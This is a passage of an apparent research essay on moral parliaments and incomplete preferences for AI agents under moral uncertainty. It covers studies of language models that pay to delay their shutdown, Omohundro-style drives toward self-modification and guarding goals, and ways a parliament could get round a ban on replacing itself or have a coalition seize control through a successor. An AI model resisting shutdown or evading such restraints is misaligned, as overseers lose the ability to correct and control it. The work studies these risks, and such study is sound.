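Factual evidence can also change the delegates' influence if they disagree about the facts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties with different beliefs and values who build a machine together. He asks which policies are Pareto optimal when each party judges them by the beliefs it holds before the machine starts.

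In his example, a robot will give a cake to Alice or Bob, or split it between them. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If Alice gets the cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from splitting it. A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities won't divide the cake this way. It splits the cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it all to one person, whatever the colour, if her weight is outside that range. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, it is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to one of them, but it still can't give both of them an expected 27.

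Critch proved that every Pareto optimal policy works like a series of such bets. At each step, the machine multiplies each party's expected value by that party's starting weight and by the probability that party had assigned to the machine's observations so far. Influence therefore moves towards the party whose predictions came true. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind and observed it settling bets.

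To apply this to sentience, suppose again that the human delegate puts the chance that shrimp are sentient at 20% and the animal delegate puts it at 80%. The human delegate starts with 90% of the weight and the animal delegate with 10%. Scientists run studies that each give the right answer 90% of the time. The human delegate expects a positive result with probability (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.26, and the animal delegate expects one with probability 0.74.

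| What the studies find | Human view's weight | Animal view's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 10% |
| One positive result | 76% | 24% |
| One negative result | 96% | 4% |
| A long run of positive results | 69% | 31% |
| A long run of negative results | 97% | 3% |

Even overwhelming evidence of sentience raises the animal view's weight to only 31%, because the human delegate had given sentience 20% credence and so wasn't completely wrong.

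It is odd that the human view loses weight. If it holds that only people matter, the discovery that shrimp feel pain doesn't refute it. Its delegate loses influence because it lost a bet. Critch offers another reading, in which the machine gradually learns which party's values are correct, but calls this a bit unnatural because it ties what ought to be done to facts about the world.

Mongin would call the agreement behind such bets spurious. If the agent gave all its delegates the same probability that shrimp are sentient, as he prefers, they would predict every study's results equally well, and Critch's weights would never change. Evidence of sentience would instead raise the expected value of helping shrimp. Shifting weights therefore suit a funder whose outlooks include different factual beliefs better than they suit an agent whose views differ only about what matters.

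Critch also lists what his result leaves out. It doesn't determine the starting weights, so a policy that ignores one party completely still counts as Pareto optimal. It doesn't account for what each party could get without a deal. It also assumes both parties know each other's beliefs, although each may have a reason to misreport its beliefs or exaggerate its alternatives.

The machine needs to remember what it has seen, since the weights depend on it. Memory is also needed when objectives discount the future differently, according to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), because the rewards must then depend on earlier events as well as on the current state, which is what "non-Markovian" means.

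### Delegates trained by reinforcement learning

Ecoffet and Lehman tried out bargaining between moral views in software. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They gave each view its own reward function, fixed the agent's credences, and compared two voting rules:

- Nash voting, which is unrelated to the Nash product, trains each view as a separate player with an equal budget of votes for each episode. Players vote for or against every action, larger votes cost more, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total.
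- Variance voting doesn't let the views vote tactically. It uses variance normalization, one of the rules Gustafsson criticized, with each view's spread averaged over the situations the agent meets.

The agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. A utilitarian view counted everyone harmed, and a deontological view counted only harm the agent caused.

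In the basic version, the agent could divert the trolley from a group of up to ten people towards one bystander. Under Nash voting, the view with more credence won however many people were on the track, because each player spent its whole budget on the only decision that mattered. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, without knowing the stakes of the second, the players sometimes saved votes and the stakes began to affect the outcome.

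In another version, the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. These options scored −1, −2 and minus the number of people on the track under the utilitarian view, and −4, −1 and 0 under the deontological view. Diverting the trolley is the natural compromise, and variance voting chose it when the credences were close, but Nash voting almost never did.

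Variance voting failed in a different way when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that neither view wanted. The agent then often did nothing instead of diverting the trolley. The scale of each view's votes also depends on which situations the agent gets into, and so on its own choices. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case with two equally credible views in which going one way strengthens the vote for going the other way. An agent that has to pick one path keeps switching between the two during training and never settles.

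A third version shows a problem that can arise when delegates negotiate one step at a time. The agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. With a standard training method, the utilitarian view voted to lie because it assumed it would also control the next step. It then often lost the vote on pushing, so the agent had lied for nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by training each view to predict what the agent would actually do next.

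They also worried, without testing it, that under Nash voting a view might steer the agent into situations where another view has a lot at stake, to make that other view use up its votes. The first view would then win by moving the disagreement point.

These experiments used tiny neural networks and one training run for each variant, and Nash voting was often unstable. They show that such failures can occur, but not how often they would occur in a modern AI agent.

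### Binding contracts or open renegotiation?

If a contract is binding, it becomes the disagreement point for all later talks, and the delegates change it only when both agree. If either delegate can reopen it, they go back to the shares they would have under the current credences and options.

Suppose the delegates have agreed to put 35 into the water project and 65 into the human charity, and then the shrimp charity unexpectedly becomes twice as effective. Under a binding contract, the split stays the same, because no other plan is better for both delegates. If the animal delegate can reopen the talks, the water project gets 50, as we saw earlier. This raises the value on the all-animals view from about 21,000 to 30,000 and lowers it on the humans-only view from 98.25 to 97.5.

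Many useful deals are impossible if either side can reopen them at will. In Sempere's loan, the animal delegate would rather keep the money once repayment is due, so the human delegate wouldn't lend it. Critch's bets have the same problem, because after a positive study the human delegate would ask for its 90% weight back.

The best argument for renegotiation is that moral evidence can show that the old terms were a mistake. An agent that loses all confidence in a view shouldn't have to keep funding it because of an old contract. Lloyd's rule about past credences prevents that obligation, but it also weakens insurance.

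The agent could keep most of the benefits of both by treating debts and shares differently. New credences would set each delegate's future income, but delegates would still have to repay what they had borrowed, as long as the agent gave their views any credence. Lenders could charge for the risk that a view loses all its credence. In Sempere's loan, the human delegate needed at least $40,000 back. If the agent has a 20% chance of abandoning the animal view before year 2, and the human delegate counts the money as lost in that case, it needs a promise of $50,000. The animal delegate would pay up to $250,000, so they can still make a deal.

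The same arrangement would let a developer correct an AI agent's credences without needing its delegates' consent. Ecoffet and Lehman trained their agents on a wide range of credences so that designers could change them later without retraining. An agent would be harder to correct if it treated its internal contracts as also binding on its developer.

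## Can moral views stay incomparable without loss?

Delegates who bargain need a rule for choosing among the plans they would all accept. An agent could do without this rule by leaving options unranked whenever its moral views disagree about them. It would then prefer one option to another only if at least one view ranked it higher and none ranked it lower (a Pareto improvement).

In the shrimp case, this agent prefers a plan that includes enough of the shrimp-farm water project over the 90/10 split, because the plan is better on both views. It has no preference between giving everything to people and giving everything to shrimp, so its preferences are incomplete. Nau showed in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that if we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms, the agent's preferences are represented by a set of expected-utility functions instead of just one. With two moral views,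 we can think of the set as containing every possible exchange rate between them. The agent prefers one option to another only when the first is better at every exchange rate.

### A gap is not a tie

Thornley's test of slightly improving one option shows that this agent isn't merely indifferent. Take a human grant and a shrimp grant of $100 each, with the values from the shrimp case:

| | Humans-only view | All-animals view |
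|---|---|---|
| Human grant of $100 | 100 | 100 |
| Human grant of $101 | 101 | 101 |
| Shrimp grant of $100 | 0 | 100,000 |

Raising the human grant to $101 doesn't give the agent a preference, because the views still disagree about which grant is better. If the two grants had been tied, the extra dollar would have broken the tie. The human grant would have to reach $100,000 to be as good as the shrimp grant on the all-animals view. Enlarging the shrimp grant would never end the disagreement, because on the humans-only view it has no value at any size.

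### How to lose a dollar

Suppose the agent holds the $100 human grant, and a trader offers to swap it for the $100 shrimp grant. The agent has no preference, so it may accept. The trader then offers a $99 human grant for the shrimp grant. Again the agent has no preference and may accept. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with $99 for people when it could have kept $100, which is a loss on both views.

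The voting agent preferred every swap it paid for. This agent's preferences allow the swaps but don't require them, so it may or may not lose the dollar. If it tosses a coin whenever it has no preference, it loses the dollar a quarter of the time.

John Wentworth's post *Why Subagents?* suggested that an agent like this should swap only for something it strictly prefers. This rule blocks the money pump but also makes the agent miss some beneficial trades. Suppose the agent holds a $99 human grant, and the trader will exchange it for the shrimp grant and then the shrimp grant for a $100 human grant. The agent refuses the first swap because it doesn't strictly prefer the shrimp grant, so it never gets the extra dollar.

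Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent could have kept also blocks the money pump. An agent that has given up $100 for people remembers this and turns down $99 for people.

To collect the extra dollar as well, the agent has to look ahead. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proposes a rule for this, Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent compares whole plans, discards any that another available plan beats, and picks freely among the rest. As it goes along, it also rules out plans that were worse than an alternative it had earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could foresee. The proofs hold with or without uncertainty and don't need fully transitive preferences. They only require that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference. The voting agent's cycle does contain one,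 so the proofs don't apply to that agent.

Comparing whole plans also helps with Gustafsson's example of the paper about morality. Always going up was worth 3.4 on each view and always going down was worth 4, so the agent can discard the first plan without an exchange rate. It may still plan to go up only if the paper favours view 1, or only if it favours view 2. But it has to remember which plan it picked, because once it has read the paper, the views disagree about up and down whichever view the paper favours. An agent that chose again at that point might go up in both cases.

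Uncertainty raises another problem. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two envelopes contains the $100 human grant and which contains the $100 shrimp grant, and someone adds a dollar to the grant in the left envelope. However the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the contents, so a principle called Statewise Maximality allows it to take either envelope. Stochastic Dominance requires it to take the left one, because each envelope is equally likely to hold either grant and the left one holds a dollar more. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the second principle. An agent that first calculates each view's expected value would also take the left envelope, which is worth 50.5 against 50 on the humans-only view and 50,550.5 against 50,050 on the all-animals view.

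### How past choices narrow later ones

An agent that avoids losses by remembering its options has less freedom later on. Sempere's two yearly budgets show how this process, trammelling, works. The yearly $100,000 buys 50 animal units or 10 human units in year 1, and 20 or 25 in year 2. If the agent gives each year's money to one cause, it can reach these totals:

| Year 1, then year 2 | Animal units | Human units |
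|---|---|---|
| Animals, then animals | 70 | 0 |
| Animals, then people | 50 | 25 |
| People, then people | 0 | 35 |
| People, then animals | 20 | 10 |

1. In year 1, the agent may fund either cause.
2. Suppose it funds people. It remembers that it could have funded animals first and people second, for 50 animal units and 25 human units.
3. In year 2, its views disagree about the two grants. But funding animals would bring the totals to 20 and 10, which is worse on both views than what it could have had. It therefore has to fund people again.

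By year 2, the agent acts as if a human unit were worth at least 5 animal units. If it had funded animals in year 1, it would still be free to fund either cause.

More choices narrow the range further. Suppose the agent funds animals in year 1 and people in year 2. These choices fit any exchange rate between 0.8 and 5 animal units per human unit. In year 3, the money buys 30 animal units or 10 human units. That rate of 3 is within the range, so the agent can fund either. If it funds animals, the upper limit falls to 3. In year 4, the money buys 40 animal units or 10 human units, and the agent has to fund animals. If it funded people instead, it could have swapped its choices in years 3 and 4 and gained 10 animal units without losing any human units.

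If each free choice halves the range, ten choices shrink it from 4.2 to about 0.004. The agent is then almost a single maximizer, with an exchange rate set by arbitrary choices. Grants that can't be divided leave it somewhat more freedom, because exact swaps between years are harder to find.

### Is that really trammelling?

Petersen would say that an agent that foresaw all four years hasn't been trammelled. He uses "trammelled" to mean that the set of permitted options has shrunk, and this agent was permitted to choose any undominated plan when it started. It picked one and is now carrying it out. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it still picked the direction arbitrarily.

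In an exchange under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that this only moves the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that the pick doesn't reveal a preference, since the agent might pick differently if it faced the same choice again.

Wentworth's point matters more to a charity waiting for a grant, because the agent's later spending may be just as predictable as a maximizer's. A developer who runs many copies of the agent has more reason to care about Petersen's point, because two fresh copies could settle on very different exchange rates, while two copies of a single maximizer would share one.

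Petersen accepts that some trammelling occurs when the agent faces choices it hadn't imagined. For example, an agent that gave up the $100 human grant for the shrimp grant may then unexpectedly be offered a $99 human grant in its place. It must refuse, even though its views disagree about which of these two grants is better.

He also proves a limit on this effect. Suppose the agent can rank all human grants against each other and all shrimp grants against each other, but can't rank any human grant against any shrimp grant. Then it remains free to choose either the best human grant or the best shrimp grant, however many choices it has made.

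The proof assumes that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. This assumption usually fails for moral views. On both views, spending nothing is worse than a mixed grant to people and shrimp, so the agent can rank spending nothing below many mixtures, but it can't rank those mixtures against each other. A weaker result still holds, that the agent can choose freely among options that it can't rank against each other and that no other option beats.

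But this freedom can leave both views with less. Suppose the agent funds people in year 1 without expecting a second budget. Petersen's rule for unforeseen choices ignores the options the agent would have had if it had chosen differently, so it seems to let the agent fund animals in year 2. The totals are then 20 and 10, whereas funding animals first and people second would have given 50 and 25. A single maximizer would never make both choices, even without foresight, because no single exchange rate justifies both.

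### A contract between the delegates

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell withdrew the suggestion that an agent should swap only for what it strictly prefers. They argued that incomplete preferences are unstable, because the delegates inside such an agent would gain by agreeing in advance to complete them.

Their example is about two people choosing a pizza, but the same numbers work for three projects:

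| | Human view | Animal view |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 2 | 1 |
| Project B | 3 | 2 |
| Project C | 1 | 3 |

Both views prefer B to A, but they disagree about how C compares with A and B. If either delegate can veto a swap, the human delegate blocks a swap from A to C and the animal delegate blocks a swap from C to B.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to start with A or C. If it has A, someone will offer it C, and if it has C, someone will offer it B. The delegates veto both swaps, so the expected value is 1.5 for the human view and 2 for the animal view. If the delegates agree beforehand to give up those vetoes, the agent ends up with C half the time and B half the time, which raises the expected value to 2 for the human view and 2.5 for the animal view.

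This contract doesn't always suit both delegates. If the agent has an 80% chance of starting with C, giving up both vetoes would lower the animal view's expected value from 2.6 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery held when the delegates sign the contract. The human delegate gives up its veto for certain, and the animal delegate gives up its veto with probability 1/4. The agent still ends up with C 80% of the time, but otherwise ends up with B instead of A. The human view's expected value rises from 1.2 to 1.4, and the animal view's rises from 2.6 to 2.8.

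Whatever the result of the lottery, the agent can now rank all three projects, either in the order B, C, A or with B and C tied above A. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent that avoids dominated strategies will end up maximizing a utility function.

Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that they had considered only one rule, under which a short-sighted agent rejects any swap that some delegate dislikes. An agent that compares whole plans doesn't need a contract. In the version with even odds, it has four plans:

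| If it starts with A | If it starts with C | Human view | Animal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | Keep C | 1.5 | 2 |
| Swap for C | Swap for B | 2 | 2.5 |
| Swap for C | Keep C | 1 | 3 |
| Keep A | Swap for B | 2.5 | 1.5 |

It discards the first plan because the second is better on both views, and it may follow any of the others.

This calculation partly supports both sides. The agent avoids the loss without changing its preferences, as Thornley says. But each of the three remaining plans fits a single ranking of the projects, so someone watching the agent carry one out would see what Wentworth and Lorell predicted. The agent's preferences don't determine which ranking that will be. Even a complete ranking of the projects doesn't settle the exchange rate, since the order B, C, A fits any weight on the human view between 1/3 and 2/3.

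Petersen also questions whether an argument about delegates applies to a single agent with incomplete preferences. He asked Wentworth for a commitment that the agent itself would strictly prefer to following his rule, and he thinks his proofs show that there isn't one. Wentworth expected that the argument could be translated from delegates to a single agent but hadn't worked through the mathematics. The argument applies more directly to an agent that actually runs a delegate for each moral view. Petersen thinks collusion between the delegates would be the main initial obstacle to building an agent with incomplete preferences this way.

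Wentworth and Lorell list some weaknesses in their own argument. Their delegates look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd unless a developer or a training process sets the preferences in advance. Delegates who expect different offers might not find a lottery that suits them both, although they could bet on their disagreement. If new information arrives over time, the contract would have to specify how preferences update instead of fixing one ranking.

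### Training an AI to leave options unranked

Researchers have trained AI agents to have incomplete preferences about when they shut down, though not about morality. Thornley (2025) proposed this in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* to keep agents from resisting shutdown. He wants agents to prefer better results among trajectories (everything an agent does until shutdown) of the same length, but to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent won't give anything up to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely.

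*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) tested the training method on simple agents that moved around small grids collecting coins. The reward for a trajectory is smaller the more often the agent has already chosen one of that length in the same series of games. An agent therefore does best by varying the length and collecting as many coins as it can at each length, and these agents learned to do both.

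In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger neural networks and language models. In a typical prompt, a model could shut down after 50,000 steps with an analysis scoring 5 or 3, or after 100,000 steps with one scoring 9 or 7. Training rewarded models for choosing randomly between the analyses scoring 5 and 9 and for avoiding the other two.

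The researchers later found that the order of the options had partly caused their language-model results. They reran the experiments with bigger models and the options in random order, and published the new results in an October 2026 update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. On a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing evenly between two, the trained models scored between 0.65 and 0.88, while models that got an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06. The trained models also chose the better result at each length almost every time.

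A further test checked whether models would pay for a later shutdown. In one prompt, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a result scoring 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a result scoring 9. It can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but this lowers the two scores to 1 and 7. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, although the result is worse at each length. An agent that was neutral about length would decline. The table shows how often the models paid, both in this test and in one where paying raised the expected score by less:

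| Language model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, new reward | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training helped, but every model still paid in about two-thirds or more of its answers on the main test. The training seems to have done more than add randomness, since randomness would push the rates towards 50% and two models fell below that when the gain was small. The trained models still changed their shutdown time in at least 95% of cases where doing so improved the result at one length without worsening it at the other.

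These results suggest that training can produce something like a preference gap. The models chose randomly between lengths even when the options had different scores, whereas an indifferent model would usually have picked the higher-scoring one.

Moral views would be harder to train on than trajectory lengths. A trainer can easily measure a trajectory's length, but to reward an agent for respecting two moral views, the trainer would need to know how good each option is according to each view. A project can also serve several views at once, whereas a trajectory has only one length. An agent that learned to choose randomly between "human projects" and "animal projects" might not notice that the shrimp-farm water project was an improvement according to both views.

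A missing preference also means something different in these experiments, where a model lacks a preference between two options if it chooses randomly between them. An agent that leaves people and shrimp unranked could fund people every time without preferring to do so.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes this kind of training for making agents forgo large gains. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life or 1,000 in a long one. If it chooses each half the time, it collects 500.5 coins on average, and the loss grows with the number of coins it could have had. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss because it only compares results from lives of the same length. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, a claim the researchers plan to test.

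The size of the loss depends on which moral view is used to measure it. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the $100 human grant and the $100 shrimp grant expects 49,950 units less than the best available result on the all-animals view, and 50 units less on the humans-only view. Judging whether this loss is too large requires an exchange rate between the two views, which the agent doesn't have.

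### What happens to the shrimp?

If the human charity and the shrimp charity are the only options, this agent may give shrimp everything, nothing or any share in between. It can keep a 90/10 split indefinitely, and no one can show that it has wasted money by the standards of both views. Once it can fund the water project, it has to replace that split with one both views prefer, but it still doesn't need an exchange rate between them.

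However, the agent's preferences don't protect the split either. A developer could tell it to give everything to shrimp, or never to help them, and it would have no preference against either policy. The size of its credences doesn't change this, because a view with 1% credence can leave two options unranked just as a view with 99% can. If the agent tosses a fair coin whenever its views disagree, shrimp get the money half the time, even if the agent is 99% sure that they don't matter.

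The agent could use a smaller set of exchange rates, so that a view with very little credence can't block every preference. Suppose it accepts any rate from 1 to 10,000 animal points per human point. If a unit of money does 1,000 animal points of good for shrimp or 1 human point of good for people, some rates favour shrimp and others favour people, so the agent has no preference. If the figure for shrimp rises above 10,000, every rate favours shrimp, and the agent has to put them first. Many people want to avoid this result, and limiting the rates doesn't prevent it when enough animals are at stake. The agent can rule it out completely only by including a view on which shrimp have no value, or by putting no upper limit on the exchange rate.

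When the agent has no preference, something else has to determine its choice. If it tosses a new coin each year in Sempere's example, a quarter of the time it funds people first and animals second, the only plan that wastes money under both views. It would do better to choose once between whole plans, either by tossing a coin or with odds set by its credences. Without a deliberate rule, its choice may depend on something trivial, such as which charity is listed first. In the first language-model experiments, choices depended partly on the order of the options.

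## Would the agent vote to replace itself with a single maximizer?

An agent that can edit its own code could rewrite itself, or build a successor, with one fixed exchange rate between its moral views, instead of leaving such choices to a coin or to the order of a list. Omohundro (2008) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend in this direction by improving themselves, turning their goals into an explicit utility function, and then guarding that function against change. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

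### The pressure to rewrite

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference transcript, argues that competitors and natural selection put pressure only on the weaknesses that somebody is exploiting now, whereas an AI that inspects its own design can look for every possible weakness. The AI has a reason to remove each one if the repair doesn't take too many resources. Omohundro thinks this process ends in an agent that maximizes expected utility. His example is a chess machine that should also play checkers and has to decide how much each game matters. He adds that a system with many components often behaves irrationally as a whole because its components, each rational on its own, work toward different goals.

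Omohundro defines a weakness as a loss by the system's own values, but a moral parliament has several sets of values. A rewrite that one delegate considers a repair may be a loss for another, so whether the parliament would rewrite itself depends on what its delegates would agree to. Omohundro's argument also assumes that only expected-utility maximizers are safe from exploitation, which Thornley disputes.

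Sempere suggests a parliament might choose to become one agent, with an exchange rate the delegates negotiate in advance. His worry about "dangling" rates, which depend on how stubborn each side is, applies to this negotiated rate too.

### Putting a successor to the vote

In Gustafsson's news example at e = 0.1, a paper has a 60% chance of favouring whichever view is correct. The agent then chooses between going up, which is worth 5 on the favoured view and 1 on the other, and going down, which is worth 4 on both. In this section, view 1 is the human view and view 2 is the animal view. Neither Gustafsson nor Sempere has the agent vote on a successor, so the calculations here add to their work.

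1. If the delegates keep the current lottery, in which each decides with a probability equal to its view's current credence, each view expects 3.64.
2. Suppose a successor gives the views equal starting weights and updates its credences. Like any maximizer with an exchange rate between 1/2 and 2, it always goes down. Each view gets 4, a gain of 0.36, and both delegates accept.
3. A successor that follows only the animal view goes up only if the paper favours that view. The animal view expects (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 4) = 4.6, and the human view expects (0.6 × 4) + (0.4 × 1) = 2.8. The human delegate refuses.

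The delegates could also agree on a lottery between successors. The most the human delegate can demand is a 30% chance of a successor that follows only the human view and a 70% chance of one that always goes down. This lottery is worth 4.18 on the human view and 3.64 on the animal view, and the animal delegate would reject anything worse. A stubborn delegate can therefore move each view's result only between 3.64 and 4.18. The range would be wider if the current rule were worse. For example, if the agent followed My Favourite Theory, which gives each view 3.4, a stubborn delegate could get up to 4.3.

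The delegates could gain the 0.36 without a successor, though, by agreeing to go down in this one case and leaving the parliament in charge of everything else. So they don't yet have a reason to give up the parliament, even though they have a good reason to give up the lottery here.

### Why an efficient deal looks like a maximizer

Critch proved a general result about such deals. Suppose the agent can randomly choose between plans at the start, once and for all. Then a plan is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other plan is better for both parties, if and only if it maximizes some weighted sum of their expected values. The weights can't be negative, but one can be zero.

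To see why, we can plot each plan as a point, with its value on one view on the horizontal axis and its value on the other on the vertical axis. Mixing two plans can produce any point on the straight line between them, so the region of possible results has no dents. At any point on the region's outer edge, we can therefore draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

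The result fails if the agent can't randomize between plans. Suppose it has only three plans. The first is worth 4.6 on one view and 2.8 on the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is a compromise worth 3.65 on both. Neither of the other plans beats the compromise on both views, but no weighting of the views selects it. With equal weights, the compromise averages 3.65 and the others 3.7, and with unequal weights one of the others scores even higher. Newberry and Ord count this against expected choiceworthiness, which tends to choose extreme options over compromises. But if the agent can toss a coin between the two extreme plans, the toss has an expected value of 3.7 on each view, so both delegates prefer it to the compromise.

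If the delegates reach an efficient agreement, the agent will act as if it were maximizing a weighted sum, whether or not anyone rewrites its code. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, but unanimous consent limits them to those under which every view does at least as well as it does under the current parliament.

The weights may not be enough to specify the deal. The human delegate's best deal, worth 4.18 to the human view and 3.64 to the animal view, maximizes the weighted sum when the human view has a weight of 2/3 and the animal view 1/3. But two other plans, always going down and following only the human view, get the same weighted score of 4. A successor that knew only the weights could follow only the human view, which would leave the animal view with 2.8. The delegates therefore have to agree on the plan as well. Critch suggests changing the parties' utility functions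 very slightly, so that the edge of the region curves and each set of weights has only one best plan.

The delegates also have to vote before they know what the paper contains. If the paper favours the human view, the old lottery is worth 4.6 on that view and the fair successor is worth 4. The human delegate would then refuse the successor, or vote to bring the lottery back if the successor were already running. Both views gain from the deal only if neither delegate can cancel it alone after learning what the paper contains. Newberry and Ord leave open when a moral parliament should repeal its earlier policies.

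### What a 51% bloc can do

Under a unanimity rule, the agent can't replace itself with a maximizer of one view if any other view votes against it. But a view with 1% credence can block a successor that every other view favors, or extract large concessions in return for its vote.

Deciding by simple majority removes the veto but creates a bigger problem. Suppose the human view has 51% credence and the animal view 49%. The successors' values in the news example don't change, because they depend on the paper's reliability rather than on these credences. The human delegate can vote for a successor that follows only the human view, which gives that view 4.6 instead of the 4 it would get from the fair successor. The animal view then gets 2.8. If the successor can't be replaced, a lead of two percentage points decides the matter permanently, even if later evidence would have reversed it.

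A commenter in the forum thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* described an AI governed by several value systems that considers building a more powerful successor representing only some of them. Every value system that would keep its place votes for the successor, and the excluded ones vote against it. The commenter called this the problem of ensemble stability and reported that participants in two workshops had failed to find a voting system that reliably prevents it.

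With more than two views, a coalition may be unstable unless it also changes the voting rule. Suppose three views have 40%, 35% and 25% credence. Delegates for the two smaller views can outvote those for the largest and build a successor that represents only their own two views. The 35% view would have 58% of the votes in that successor, so its delegates could then exclude the 25% view. Delegates for the 25% view who foresaw this would join only if the successor required both partners to consent to any further change. The coalition would then have permanently excluded the view with the most credence.

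### What one draw can do

Proportional chances voting gives the animal delegate some protection in everyday decisions, but a vote on a successor may be the last vote the parliament ever holds. If the two delegates have equal credence and each votes for either the fair successor or its own, the news example gives these results:

| Human delegate votes for | Animal delegate votes for | Human view expects | Animal view expects |
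|---|---|---|---|
| Fair successor | Fair successor | 4 | 4 |
| Its own successor | Fair successor | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Fair successor | Its own successor | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Its own successor | Its own successor | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Each delegate does better by voting for its own successor, whatever the other does. They end up with 3.7 each, although both would prefer 4. Worse, the draw leaves one view in charge permanently. They can avoid this only if they can bind themselves to vote for the fair successor.

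If the parliament votes on successors repeatedly, even a view with very little credence can eventually take over. Suppose the human view has 99% credence, the two views spend a yearly budget of 100 in fixed shares, and the animal delegate votes every year for a successor that gives everything to animals. If the human delegate always votes to keep the parliament, the animal view has a 63% chance of taking over within 100 years, and people would get an average of about 62 a year instead of 99. The human delegate would do better to vote for its own takeover at the first opportunity, which gives people an expected 99 a year but ends the parliament immediately.

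In Bostrom's version, the delegates expect a lottery, but the agent takes the option with the most votes. This stops the 1% view from winning. It doesn't stop the 51% view if the delegates find no compromise, as can happen with linear returns and two charities that have nothing in common. If both delegates then vote for their own successors, the 51% view wins outright.

Newberry and Ord say we are free to stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know about the trick, but a developer who builds real delegates can't count on that. In a forum post, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose an AI moral parliament whose delegates believe that proportional chances voting decides the answer, and they present it as a restraint on power-seeking AI. Delegates that could read this proposal might stop believing that a lottery decides, and the restraint would disappear if the parliament could vote to replace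 itself.

### Can the parliament protect itself?

Another commenter replied to the comment on ensemble stability by suggesting that the delegates agree never to vote for a successor that excludes any of them. They would have to sign before they knew which proposals would come up, or in what order. Even then, a delegate that expected the first chance to exclude the others might refuse to sign.

The other proposal is to require a special rule for successors, such as unanimity, and use ordinary voting for everything else. The rule needs a definition of "successor" without loopholes, which the first commenter considered hard to write. Omohundro expects an intelligent system to look for ways around a ban on changing itself, perhaps by building a separate agent to do what it can't. A parliament with such a ban could set up an outside program, give it all its resources and claim that it had never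 replaced itself. A better rule would cover any lasting transfer of control over another view's share.

How permanent a takeover would be depends on who can reverse it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that institutions run by artificial general intelligence could pursue fixed values for at least millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers set them up and let them defend themselves. The claim is only that this is feasible, not that it is likely. If an agent only manages a charity's budget, its owner could switch it off.

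### Reasons to refuse even a fair successor

A successor with equal weights may be fair today and still stop learning. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) reaches the same conclusion as Critch's earlier work, that fixed weights aren't enough when the parties start with different beliefs. In the news example, each delegate expects the paper to favour its own view, so their beliefs differ from the start. A successor can keep one exchange rate between the views' units, but it must keep updating its credences.

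Gustafsson's other example, in which the paper raises the favoured view's credence to 3/4, shows what happens if it doesn't. Going up is worth 5 on the favoured view and 1 on the other, and going down is worth 2 and 6. By the same method as before:

- A successor that keeps both credences at 1/2 always goes down, which is worth (0.75 × 2) + (0.25 × 6) = 3 on each view.
- The parliament's lottery is worth 3.75. It gives a view 4.25 on average after favourable news and 2.25 after unfavourable news.
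- A successor that updates its credences always goes up, which is worth 4.

Both delegates should reject the first successor and accept the one that learns. But even the successor that learns can learn only about the views it started with. If someone discovers a plausible new moral view, a parliament can give that view seats. A maximizer would need a new exchange rate to include the view, and its old utility function gives it no reason to adopt one.

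The weights could also be wrong. In the original news example, suppose a developer means to count a point on each view equally but mistakenly counts an animal point as worth only 0.4 human points. The successor then follows the human view alone, and the animal view gets 2.8, less than under the lottery. With linear returns and a rate near the tipping point, a much smaller error could move the whole budget. If a parliament splits its budget by credence, a small error in the credences moves only a small share of the budget.

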